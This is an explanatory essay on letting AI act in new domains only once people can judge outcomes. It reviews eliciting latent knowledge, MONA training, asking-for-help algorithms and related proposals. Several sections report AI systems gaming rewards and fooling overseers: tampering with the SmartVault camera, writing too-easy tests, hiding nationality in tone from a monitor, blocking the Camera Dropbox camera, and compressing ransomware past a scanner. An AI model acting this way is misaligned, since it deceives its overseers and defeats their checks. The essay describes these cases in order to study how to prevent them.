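# Letting AI act in new domains only as fast as people come to understand them

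## What it means to make AI wait for human understanding

One proposal for keeping powerful artificial intelligence (AI) safe is to let it act on the world in a new area only after people have learned enough about that area to tell good results from bad ones. The AI could still study any subject. The proposal matters most for systems that outperform human experts, because people cannot check such a system's plans just by reading them. Mathematics already has a gap between what AI produces and what people understand. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, point to the collection of AI-generated manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, and to a warning from Fields Medallists that producing solutions may come to take priority over understanding them. A new machine or organism that nobody understands might do a great deal of harm, whereas a proof that nobody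 understands does little on its own.

In a 2018 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (building AI systems that try to do what people want), compared two ways of training an AI. Developers can reward decisions that turn out well, as measured by a company's profits for instance, without knowing why they turned out well. Or they can reward only the decisions whose merits they understand. Christiano saw serious safety concerns in the first method, and his example of a particle accelerator shows the drawback of the second. Suppose an AI proposes a design for the accelerator and justifies it with an argument about physics that no person can follow. People can approve the design and see whether the results are good, which is a gamble. Or they can refuse because they do not understand the argument, which permanently rules out a large space of things the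 AI could do.

That loss is permanent only if people never come to understand the physics. A third option is to refuse for now and learn. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) similarly advises military commanders who lack the experience to use an opaque system well to put off using it, if possible, until they have gained that experience. In the accelerator case, though, people have to learn about the thing the tool would build rather than how to use the tool. Christiano has since moved towards a more general delay. He argued in lectures in November 2026 that AI developers should probably slow down now, according to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026).

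### A plan that only looks good

Approving a plan that nobody understands is dangerous partly because a bad plan can look exactly like a good one. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with a toy example called the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. The building has too many sensors and actuators for its owner to operate, so an AI operates them. The core of the AI is a predictor that takes what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record next. People rate these predicted videos, and the AI searches for the actions whose video will get the best rating.

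Many of the action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can only judge them by the video. They give a high rating when the video shows a diamond on its pedestal, even if the actions have swapped in a fake or tampered with the camera. Extra cameras help up to a point, but a capable enough search may find plans that defeat those too.

Yet the AI contains the information that people lack. The predictor could hardly forecast what a tampered camera will show without in some way representing the tampering. If people could get a truthful answer from it about whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, they could reject the bad plans without understanding how any of them worked.

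The hard part is getting the AI to answer honestly. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a "reporter", a part of the network that answers questions, and training it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the right answer. This could produce a reporter that translates the predictor's information into human terms, or one that reports what a person watching the video would believe. Both would answer every training question correctly, and they would differ only when the AI finds a trick that people cannot see, such as corrupting the vault's computer memory through undiscovered physical principles.

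*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem that formalises this worry. If the human or automated graders make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, and the training method does not favour one capable system over another, then training may yield the imitator, however good the feedback. If the graders do make mistakes during training, in a pattern that a system can learn, every fully capable system is the imitator. The theorem covers training that depends only on a system's behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that examine the model's internals.

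### When concepts give no definite answer

Everyone understands what it means for the diamond in the SmartVault to be gone. If the owner doesn't know whether it is gone, an honest AI could tell them. In less familiar situations, honesty may not be enough, because the question people ask may have no answer.

A concept is determinate in a particular case if it gives a definite answer in that case. A robber who swaps a diamond for a fake and runs off has clearly stolen the diamond. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues imagine someone instead replacing the diamond's atoms with new carbon atoms, one by one, over many years. Even if an AI reported the position of every atom, the owner still would not know whether to call the police.

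Their strawberry case is similar. Someone tells an AI to put a strawberry on a plate, and it assembles one from scratch. Whether the object is a strawberry depends on which patterns of atoms count as strawberries, and nobody has ever had to decide that. People can avoid this question by asking for a strawberry from a plant that grew from the seed of an earlier plant, and so on back to plants that existed before the AI did anything unusual. But this works only for things with a familiar history, and much of what a powerful AI could make would have none.

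The miasma case involves a concept that rests on a false theory. Imagine an AI that attributes influenza to viruses, and people who attribute it to miasma, or bad air. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and the people ask whether miasma was present. Christiano and colleagues think the AI should answer yes, because something real caused the pattern that the word picks out. If someone had poisoned the guests instead, it should answer no. The people's theory is too vague to settle some cases in between, such as whether miasma passed between two friends who shared a cup on a windy hill. The right answer in such cases is a problem for philosophy more than for machine learning.

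Another of their examples, whether some alien form of life has moral value, has higher stakes, and answering it might take concepts that people do not have yet. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the 2021 work, names the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. The 2026 theorem does not address that difficulty, because Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables. They leave open what an honest answer would be when a question refers to something with no counterpart in the AI's model.

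Christiano and colleagues set the unclear cases aside because they think getting truthful answers to clear questions, which they call narrow elicitation, may be enough to keep people safe in the meantime. Under a gate, by contrast, the AI does not bring about a result if people cannot yet say whether it would be good.

### The gate

The gate is the rule that an AI may study a domain freely but may act in it only once people can judge the outcomes. An open gate means that people are in a position to approve or reject a particular action, not that they have approved it.

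A domain is a kind of action with its own characteristic effects, such as releasing engineered microbes or redesigning a payment system. Domains do not match academic subjects. Sequencing a bacterium's genome and releasing the bacterium both belong to microbiology, but only the release changes the soil. The boundaries between domains are partly a matter of choice. Treating all of biology as one domain would either keep AI waiting for a very long time or allow it to do far too much, while treating every strain as its own domain would require case-by-case approval, with nothing people learn carrying over. A workable test is whether the questions that let people judge the last action would also let them judge the next. If the next action has effects that those questions don't cover, it belongs to a new domain.

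AI can study a new domain without waiting because study produces the knowledge people are waiting for, and its mistakes stay on paper or in a sealed room. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general case for separating study from action, since a capable system can analyse a problem and recommend a course without having authority to carry it out. It also warns that restrictions on action must cover indirect routes, because people and other software can turn a system's outputs into actions. A farmer who grows a microbe from an AI's recipe has acted in the domain even if the AI has not, so the restrictions must also apply when people use AI designs.

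A second difficulty is that some things can be learned only by acting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "sandboxing", which limits how an AI can directly affect the world, but notes that this is not always an option when the AI's job is to act in the world. A rule that makes AI wait for human understanding can count an experiment as study if the experimenters can stop it and its effects stop with it. Anything that could outlast the experiment or escape it counts as action.

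If AI must wait for human understanding, someone has to decide who needs to understand. One expert is the quickest to teach, but then nobody can catch the expert's mistakes, and if every citizen had to follow the biology, the gate would never open. Zhu and colleagues suggest that how much understanding is adequate depends on who needs it and what for, so a materials scientist and a community representative can each understand a technology well enough for their own responsibilities. They also suggest that a group can understand something collectively if its members know different things, can find and combine what the others know, and can examine their disagreements. For the gate, this suggests that a profession must be able to work out what an action leads to, and that the public, or people who answer to it, must be able to say whether the result is worth having.

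The public will have to take a lot on trust. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can justify deploying an advanced AI without sufficient understanding, which can take two forms. With direct grasp, a decision-maker can personally reconstruct and defend part of the case. With warranted deference, the decision-maker cannot, but knows what role that part plays and has good grounds to trust the people who produced it. Deference has limits. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Christiano pictured a judge who knows no calculus hearing a debate between two quantum physicists, and observed that societies have no good record of settling arguments across very large gaps in expertise. The public can reasonably defer to biologists about where a microbe will spread, but deferring to them about whether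 that spread is good would hand over the judgment that the gate is meant to keep with the public.

Zhu and colleagues want people to understand AI's work, but they write that human comprehension "need not precede every action". In one of their examples, an AI repairs an automated service and puts the verified fix into use while an engineer reconstructs the fault in a parallel environment. They make an exception when a human decision depends on the understanding. Under the gate, opening each new domain counts as such a decision. Routine repairs inside an open domain could still go ahead as they propose.

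### Three levels of understanding

Understanding an action can mean being able to predict its effects, knowing the mechanism that causes them, or being able to judge whether the result is better or worse than the alternatives. Prediction and explanation often arrive together in ordinary science, but they may not with AI. Christiano and colleagues compare a more powerful future version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does but might well cost much more to train. They can imagine a future biology made up of large networks that predict well but that nobody understands.

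The gate requires people to be able to judge outcomes, which means that, given honest answers to their questions, they can reliably tell whether a result is better or worse than the alternatives. The AI can supply the predictions, and people can often judge a result without knowing how it comes about. People who believed that bad air caused disease could judge a vaccination campaign by counting the sick, even though they were wrong about why it worked. They would run into trouble later, because they would not think to ask whether the virus might change by next winter. People therefore need to understand enough of the mechanism to know what to ask.

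That definition depends on the condition "given honest answers." The theorem of Friedl and colleagues is a reason not to take the AI's honesty for granted. Where people cannot count on it, they have to check the predictions themselves, so they need to understand far more before the gate opens, including a good deal of the mechanism.

People can also believe they understand when they do not. Barrett and colleagues propose testing whether a decision-maker can reason through the case, explain it, predict how it would change if conditions changed, challenge it, and say how it would need revising. The decision-maker also lists what they do not understand and notes whether the decision depends on each gap. Barrett and colleagues worked out such tests for two scenarios, one of them a robotics company that wants an AI to write its product code. They have not yet tried the tests on real decision-makers,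 so nobody knows how well the tests distinguish understanding from fluent talk.

### Soil microbes at the gate

In a hypothetical case, an AI proposes a bacterium that lives on wheat roots and turns nitrogen from the air into fertiliser. Nobody has released anything like it, and AI is not yet allowed to act in its domain, which is engineered microbes that feed crops and persist in open soil.

The AI starts with study, modelling the organism and designing a genome. Technicians grow the bacterium in sealed chambers of soil from many farms, and they can sterilise a chamber at any time. A trial in an open field would not count as study, because rain and boots carry bacteria off the plot.

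Soil scientists ask the AI how far the bacterium would spread, how long it would last and whether it would pass its new genes to wild bacteria. With the SmartVault in mind, they check the forecasts with instruments that the AI does not control. Over several seasons the forecasts match the measurements, even in soils that the scientists chose to try to make the AI fail. People can now predict the effects, at least inside the chambers.

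Then someone asks whether the soil will stay healthy. The AI answers truthfully and at length that yields will rise and the ground will hold water as well as before, but a third of the native bacterial species will disappear, and the community that replaces them will resemble nothing on record. The word "healthy" worked well enough on ordinary farmland because fertile soil there also tended to be full of life and to recover from drought. In the treated soil these properties no longer occur together, and no further fact from the AI would settle whether the soil is healthy.

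So people have to work out what they valued about healthy soil. Ecologists go back to the chambers and learn that the lost species matter mainly after floods. Farmers find that they care most about whether they could return to ordinary wheat if the supplier failed. Neighbours worry about meadow flowers, which do badly in nitrogen-rich soil. This process involves both discovery and decision. It produces a list of narrower questions that do have answers, such as whether a field can return to its earlier state within five years, and a rough agreement about how to rank the results.

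The next step is a test similar to one Barrett and colleagues suggest. Separate panels of scientists, farmers and neighbours rank pairs of outcomes, including some from climates they have not studied. They defend their rankings against objections, say what evidence would change their minds, and list what they do not know. Several rankings depend on whether the bacterium would survive ten winters, which nobody knows, so the AI is not yet allowed to proceed. Nobody can explain why one of the bacterium's enzymes folds as it does either, but that does not prevent approval because no ranking depends on it.

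Chambers are a poor substitute for ten winters, but the panels can open a smaller domain that covers only releases on isolated plots, using a version of the bacterium that dies without a nutrient the farmer supplies. They can already judge the outcomes there, because the chambers have shown that this version dies reliably and the worst likely result is a few spoiled fields. The plots run until the panels can answer the question about winters, and then the larger domain opens. People may still reject the bacterium then. If they accept it, the AI can adapt the strain to barley or to drier regions without another wait, as long as the panels' questions still cover the effects. For a microbe that breaks down plastic in seawater, the process would have to start from the beginning.

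## The case for waiting until people understand

In the soil case, people noticed that they could no longer say what counted as "healthy", and they had time to work out what they had meant by the word. Supporters of a gate worry most about cases in which nobody notices. In those cases, people would keep making judgments that felt as sound as ever but now had little connection to what they cared about, and a powerful AI would act on them.

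### Values far from the conditions that formed them

A trained model often does badly on inputs unlike its training data, a problem known as distributional shift. It can also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone found by searching for ways to make it fail. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argued in December 2018 that human values probably have both weaknesses. The two posts that set out the argument and some remedies appear in *Human-AI Safety*, an index on the discussion forum LessWrong.

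People's moral instincts also come from a narrow range of experience, and Dai thinks an AI could take people outside that range even while trying to help them. It might give them so much power, or such strange choices, that their moral development could not keep up and judgments based on their values became essentially random. While searching for what someone most wants, it might find something that one part of their mind cannot resist, like a stronger version of today's addictive games. If people asked it for moral guidance, it might produce arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive.

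Deliberate manipulation would make this worse. Dai thinks manipulation is easier than defending against it, because an AI can check whether it has changed someone's mind, but it is unclear how to tell manipulation from useful discussion.

One of Dai's examples is a computer game that has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. The player has to decide whether it is acceptable to shut the game down, and whether it matters that the game is saved first, that nobody plans to resume it, or that identical creatures live on in other copies. Dai would not trust anyone's instincts on these questions. Leaving the game running may also be wrong, because it could waste resources that might do more good elsewhere. A gate would help most before the creatures existed, by keeping AI from making such worlds until people could answer the player's questions.

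Several commenters on the posts disagreed. One asked how values could be mistaken, since they are the standard by which a person judges. This commenter expected to feel indifferent between two completely alien situations rather than to choose at random. Dai answered that people apply their values to a mental model of a situation, so they cannot evaluate a situation they cannot model. Another commenter pointed out that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike the one humans evolved in. Dai agreed that reasoning and instinct can check each other, but doubted that this would protect people from a much more powerful persuader, since cults already overcome both.

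Waiting would prevent mistakes that people recognise only after acting, though not mistakes they would never discover. For example, someone might act on a bad argument the evening they hear it, then see through it after a month of thought. A third commenter overlooked this possibility in arguing that the problem is hopeless if people can never recognise the situations in which their values fail, and that people are safe if they can.

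Dai suggested remedies other than a gate. One was an AI that ultimately answers to idealised people, such as copies of human minds in a safe virtual environment, who would face new experiences only when they were ready. Another was to work out what doing philosophy consists of and teach an AI to do it. Dai also warned that AI might speed up technology more than moral and philosophical progress, and thought that stopping AI development might turn out to be the only way to prevent this. A gate is a less drastic response to the same worry, because it would slow only the use of discoveries.

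Christiano and colleagues raise a related problem in their 2021 report, under the heading "Humans going crazy off distribution". Suppose people start breathing slightly different air from what they are adapted to. Nobody feels ill, but their thinking very slowly goes wrong. Even an outside observer might not notice, because by the time the effects matter, they are too subtle and too far from present experience to look like a mistake.

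An AI that detects manipulation by comparing many possible futures, and distrusting conclusions that people reach in only a few of them, would go wrong here. People would eventually lose their reason in most of the possible atmospheres, so the future in which they stayed sane would look suspicious. Christiano and colleagues would therefore have the AI favour conditions close to those people are adapted to, even if it does not know why a particular change would be harmful. It could shield people from some changes, or agree with other AIs to make changes slowly. They expect a slow, conservative path to work well enough at first, and see the problem as a general challenge of fast technological change rather than a failure of alignment.

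The atmosphere example suggests that a gate should be strictest about anything that alters the people who do the judging. Engineers can see a badly designed bridge fall, but people may lose the ability to see that anything is wrong if a change damages their judgment, and they would still pass any test of understanding they had set for themselves. This risk is the main reason to wait. Delay can do harm, some of it serious, but people can still decide to go ahead later, and they may never want to go back once their judgment has changed.

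### Waiting on the scale of a civilisation

Some philosophers have proposed waiting on a much larger scale. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord suggests that humanity should protect itself from catastrophes that could destroy its future, then take a long time to work out which future would be best before making major irreversible changes. Ord calls this period the long reflection and guesses that it could be worth spending centuries on, while ordinary life and most kinds of progress continued. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill doubts that anything like it will happen but treats it as an ideal worth approximating. The long reflection is a form of deferral, which means leaving questions of value to later, wiser people while keeping their options open.

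The economist Robin Hanson objected in a 2021 blog post that irreversible change is not unusual. Many people's small choices push in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. Preventing such changes for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive global control than guarding against a few specific dangers such as nuclear war, and Hanson thinks that control would amount to a world government.

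The objection is weaker against a gate, which restricts AI and leaves people free to change the world as they already do. But the difference shrinks as AI does more of the world's work. If most new things came from AI, the gate would cover most of the change Hanson has in mind.

In October 2025, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would stay until there was strong public support for development and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. The statement's signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and people from well outside the field, such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

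A gate also relies on both experts and the public, but it would let people build a very capable AI to study, while the statement's ban would not. The ban is safer if such an AI could not be kept from acting, but it would require scientists to agree about the safety of something nobody had built. With a gate, they could take up narrower questions one domain at a time, using the AI's own research, though they would have many more questions to answer.

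### Rewarding only steps that people can foresee

A rule that tells an AI to wait may not help much if training has taught the AI to pursue plans that nobody can understand. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", that is meant to prevent this.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, and training strengthens those that lead to the most reward over the whole task. An early step gets credit for rewards that come much later, even if no person can see the connection. This lets the agent discover excellent plans, but also learn to use its early steps to corrupt the measurements that determine its later rewards.

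MONA removes the credit for later rewards. It works as follows:

1. The agent takes a step.
2. An overseer, which can be a person or a model that stands in for one, estimates how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to.
3. Training strengthens or weakens the step according to its immediate reward plus this estimate, and ignores everything that happens afterwards.

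An ordinary agent learns to maximise R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ, where R₁ is the reward for the current step and R₂ to Rₙ are the rewards for later steps. A MONA agent learns to maximise R₁ + A₁, where A₁ is the overseer's estimate. It can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to make money by sending out ransomware. Its developers scan outgoing code for anything malicious, but with ordinary training the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. With MONA it would have no incentive to learn this, because compressing the code would not look useful to the overseer. This works even if the overseer has never thought about compression.

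They tested the method in three simple environments. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy, and then bad code that passed them. With MONA, it got a lower measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

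In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed this. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and its decisions stayed the same when the researchers changed the nationality on the form.

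The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect twice the reward. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the data that the original team released. The agent with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and did what its designers intended 99.9% of the time.

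That MONA agent had an overseer with perfect foresight. Heath replaced the overseer with simple classifiers trained on examples to recognise good and bad moves. In the best run the agent still never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. The trials used at most about 3,000 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings were run only once. The agent may have avoided cheating only because it had learned to do very little. So it is unclear how well MONA works with the imperfect overseers people would actually have.

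The overseer's estimate also has to come from foresight rather than results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model later made, the cheating returned because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the copy. An overseer could instead ask a research team or a prediction market for a forecast, which would allow a wider range of plans. But the overseer would then have to trust the forecasters to point out a trick rather than just predict that it would succeed.

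The method limits performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think a MONA agent would have struggled to learn that move, if it could have learned it at all, because human overseers would not have seen its value. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they considered too weak to justify the loss in performance. MONA also does not prevent harmful actions that earn a high reward in a single step, such as flattering the overseer.

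MONA is stricter than a gate in one respect, because its overseer needs to see why each step is useful. A gate lets AI use methods that nobody can explain, such as the soil bacterium's puzzling enzyme, if people can judge the result. However, MONA includes no check on the overseer's judgment. An overseer who misunderstood a domain without realizing it would confidently approve bad steps, so people would still need some way to decide which domains the overseer understands.

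### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

An AI that may act only in open domains has to recognise when it is about to leave them. Benjamin Plaut, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, studies agents that notice unfamiliar situations and ask a mentor what to do. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty counter and now finds a vase in the way. Its training doesn't show whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or unimportant, so it should ask.

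*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) works out when such an agent can be safe. At each step the agent either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it the right action. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of getting through the whole run without one. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's. The aim is for regret to approach zero as runs get longer, while the agent asks for help in a shrinking share of steps.

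In general, an agent cannot both rarely ask its mentor for help and reliably avoid catastrophe. Suppose situations fall into a great many groups, and knowing the right action in one group doesn't help in the others. An agent that rarely asks will keep meeting groups it has never asked about, and it will have to guess. Over a long enough run, it will almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

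The result changes if similar situations call for similar actions. Plaut and colleagues assume that using the mentor's answer from one situation in another adds a risk no greater than a fixed multiple of the distance between the two situations. They also assume that the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are not catastrophic. Their algorithm keeps a set of candidate rules for what the mentor would do, giving more weight to those that have matched the mentor's answers. It usually follows one of these rules, but it asks for help occasionally at random and whenever it is about to take an action that the mentor has not chosen in any situation close enough to the current one. With this algorithm, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help approach zero.

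The rate at which the AI asks for help may approach zero very slowly. According to the formula in the proof, if situations differ in only one dimension, a run has to be about 64 times as long to halve the guaranteed maximum rate. With ten dimensions, it has to be more than four trillion times as long. The algorithm could do much better than its guarantee in practice, but the proof alone does not show that an AI in a complicated world would soon stop needing constant help.

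Recognising an unfamiliar situation is also hard. Plaut describes experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the wall. They then tested ways for the agent to decide when to hand over to an expert. Several established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than handing over at random.

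Language models did better in another experiment that Plaut reports, in which 12 models used software tools in 144 simulated tasks. The researchers told the models to stop if they could not rule out bad consequences or did not know enough to judge them. On a scale from 0 to 3, average safety rose by 0.40 and average helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The researchers did not compare this with a prompt that simply asked for safe behaviour, so the option to stop may not explain the whole improvement.

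For a gate, the main limitation of the ask-for-help results is that they depend on the mentor. They guarantee that the agent will do almost as well as the mentor, which is reassuring if the mentor is a surgeon supervising a surgical robot. But in a closed domain, nobody knows the right answer yet. If an AI had asked soil scientists on the first day whether to release the new bacterium, they would have guessed, and the theorem would guarantee only that the AI would do about as well as someone who was guessing. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application. A gate imposes a similar rule, but their algorithm does not help people become good enough mentors to open the gate.

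Plaut also describes a 2026 result, proved with a co-author, for agents without a mentor. The agent can either follow what it learned in training or fall back on an action known to be safe. It starts with familiar situations, explores gradually outwards, and stops acting in regions where the results are bad. The panels likewise allowed isolated plots before open fields. The proof assumes that results get worse gradually rather than suddenly as situations become less familiar, and that the agent receives a correct score each time it acts. In a closed domain people cannot yet provide that score, because they do not know which results are better.

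### Learning from the model and acting without it

In another proposal, microscope AI, the AI never acts. People train a model to make predictions, study its internals to find out what it has learned, and use that knowledge to make their own decisions. The idea comes from Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, and Evan Hubinger described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019).

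In the soil case, scientists could train a model on measurements from thousands of fields and look inside it to see how it predicts which fields will recover from a flood. They might find that it uses a relationship between two groups of bacteria that no soil scientist had considered. They could test the relationship in sealed chambers, teach it to others, and breed a better wheat or microbe themselves. They would not have to trust the model's description of what it had learned, since they would be examining that knowledge directly.

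Microscope AI closely fits the case for waiting, because people would act only on what they had learned. They would have to turn a network's internal calculations into ideas they could use, which is difficult. They could also misread what they found, so they would need to check that they could predict new cases without the model's help. If they used a discovery to make something new, they would still have to judge whether the result was good.

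In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Hubinger points out that the usefulness of microscope AI depends on what people want AI for. It could be enough if they mainly want better knowledge for large decisions, but it would not be enough if they want AI to do the work itself, such as running a factory. A person would then have to make every decision that the AI could have made faster.

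## The case for protecting people and letting AI act beyond their understanding

A gate would keep AI out of a new domain until people understood it, even if its actions there endangered nobody. On a rival view, only questions of value need to wait. AI could run factories, make discoveries and earn money in ways that nobody understands, as long as people stayed safe and could decide later what to do with the results. Christiano and colleagues sketched this view in the appendices of their 2021 report but left many details open.

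### Asking whether people are safe

Christiano and colleagues think people could steer an AI far more powerful than the SmartVault's by asking whether they would be safe and have room to grow wiser. They would need to know whether what the AI was building threatened them, but they would not need to understand everything about it. If AIs were building a complicated factory in Tanzania, for example, people would have to be able to find out whether it would make tiny drones that would kill everyone.

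Christiano and colleagues doubt that narrow elicitation has to cover unclear cases to keep people safe. In a future that is going well, people lead recognisable lives, and it is obvious whether they are alive and healthy. If that has become unclear, perhaps because machines have replaced much of their brains, something has already gone wrong, and people can reject the plan without settling the question. Rejecting such plans would rule out some futures that might be good, such as one where everyone lives as a computer simulation, but people could still choose those futures later.

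The AI's answers also have to cover why a scene looks reassuring. People on camera may look healthy because they are healthy. They may also be actors or automata, or have tiny computers controlling their neurons, because someone worked hard to make the scene look normal. The AI must not give the ordinary explanation when it is false, but it does not have to describe the real one. It could say that something beyond human understanding had happened, and people would know enough to reject the plan.

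Suppose Alice asks Bob for the capital of France, and a machine that has replaced part of his brain makes him say "Paris". The explanation that Bob learned the answer at school would be plainly false. If she instead asks him for a random number, and tiny machines in his brain make him say "7", Christiano and colleagues would let the AI call this answer random, because people have no better explanation for such choices. They accept that narrow elicitation will miss such interference.

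### Choosing whom to trust tomorrow

Many different actions would keep people safe, and some would have effects far in the future that nobody alive can evaluate. Christiano and colleagues suggest that today's person should judge only the next day, and should choose who does the judging after that. In its simplest form, the procedure works as follows:

1. The AI predicts the people who might exist tomorrow, depending on what it does. Most of them are versions of its user.
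2. The user asks plain questions about what happened to each of them, and picks the one whose decisions the user would trust most. Call this person H₁.
3. The AI predicts whom H₁ would pick from the same range of possible futures, after asking the same kind of questions. This is H₂, who picks H₃, and so on.
4. After a great many rounds, the AI predicts how much the last person in the chain would like each action open to it today, and takes the one that person likes best.

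Suppose Ana's AI can lock her front door tonight or leave it open. Tomorrow's Ana will have eaten if it locks the door and missed a meal if it doesn't. Today's Ana would rather trust the one who has eaten. That Ana might in turn prefer to trust a version of herself who spent the next day talking a problem over with friends rather than alone. Much further along this chain is someone who has studied alien life for decades and can say whether a certain form of it matters morally. Today's Ana doesn't know whether it does, but if that person would want the aliens left alone, her AI has a reason not to destroy them now.

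The user can also choose someone else, for instance when the user is about to die or knows someone wiser. Two AI systems could debate which candidate deserves more trust, and each could support its predictions by asking plain questions of the AI that made them.

No AI could predict in detail what people will think after centuries of reflection, but Christiano and colleagues say it would not need to. Almost whatever people later come to value, they will want to be alive and to have the means to act on it. So the AI can keep people safe, acquire what they call flexible influence, meaning resources that serve many purposes, and hand it over when people know what they want. An AI with bad aims would have to solve a similar problem, since it would be gathering resources for future copies of itself to use.

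A chain this long could go wrong through small mistakes. If each daily handover had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake that nobody ever corrected, the chance of ten years without one would be under 3%. Christiano and colleagues consider such a risk unavoidable, because people already make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow, with no guarantee that they will end up wiser. That reply is fair as long as AI leaves the conditions for growing wiser roughly as they were, but it is weaker if AI makes each day much stranger than the last.

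The procedure also has technical gaps. The future is uncertain, so the user would be choosing among probabilities of different successors, and it is not obvious how to combine the successors' preferences. Someone later in the chain might find there is no food for the night and wish the AI had acted differently a week earlier. The AI ought to learn from that wish, but using it makes the procedure much more complicated.

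### What has to be true

Christiano and colleagues list four further assumptions:

- It is relatively easy to keep people safe and fairly happy while AI carries out complicated plans to gain influence and keep options open.
- People accept a future in which AI mostly waits for later people to work out what is good before acting on it. In the meantime it looks after the basics, as present moral views define them, and doing so does not stop it from acquiring resources.
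- The AI can reason about what people want, and what later people will say, at least as well as the report does.
- The people in the chain are basically reasonable and can manage reasoning of the same difficulty.

This view therefore also involves a lot of waiting. AI would hold back from remaking the world according to any particular idea of the good, but it would still gather the means to do so.

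All of this also depends on truthful answers, and people cannot take those for granted, given the theorem of Friedl and colleagues. In 2021 Christiano estimated a chance of perhaps 50% that there is a method for getting them that works even in the worst case. With a gate, people can at least keep a domain closed while they check the AI's predictions, but they have much less to check if the AI acts beyond people's understanding.

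### Competing while people think

The assumptions about safety and waiting amount to what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly that having good aims doesn't put an AI at a disadvantage in competing for influence. If an AI with bad aims can gain power by building mines or inventing weapons, an equally capable AI that works for people can copy the strategy and save what it gains for them.

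Christiano relied on this idea in a 2021 essay about separating deliberation from competition. Deliberation includes learning about the world, settling disagreements and working out what to want, while competition includes business, politics and war. Christiano worried that AI would speed up competition so much that the pressure to compete would determine what people came to value. People might adopt whichever ideas spread fastest, or hand decisions to whichever AI was available first, because anyone who took longer would lose.

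Suppose Alice and Bob are rivals who also disagree about what the future should be like. They could pause their competition until they settle the disagreement, but they would have to stop both fighting and any economic development that might later give one of them an advantage. Christiano thought such a pause too uncertain to rely on, though he did not dismiss it.

The alternative is to separate competing from deciding what one wants. Alice and Bob each have an AI that earns money, fights if necessary and keeps its owner safe. While the AIs compete, Alice and Bob think and talk, and once they know what they want, they tell the AIs how to use what they have won. Without AI, people can do this only to a limited extent, because spending twenty years fighting a rival changes a person. With AI, the owners' own efforts would eventually matter so little that they could leave the competition altogether.

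A gate is closer to a pause than decoupling is, although it stops only some of what AI does. Those who observe a gate may lose growth to competitors who do not. Decoupling lets the outside world change at full speed and tries to shelter people from the change. Christiano imagined people continuing to live in familiar ways and changing themselves slowly, over generations if need be. But when a commenter asked whether biological people could think for that long before AI began to settle space, Christiano replied that the essay had assumed ten years or more, perhaps a generation, and that even this might be unrealistic.

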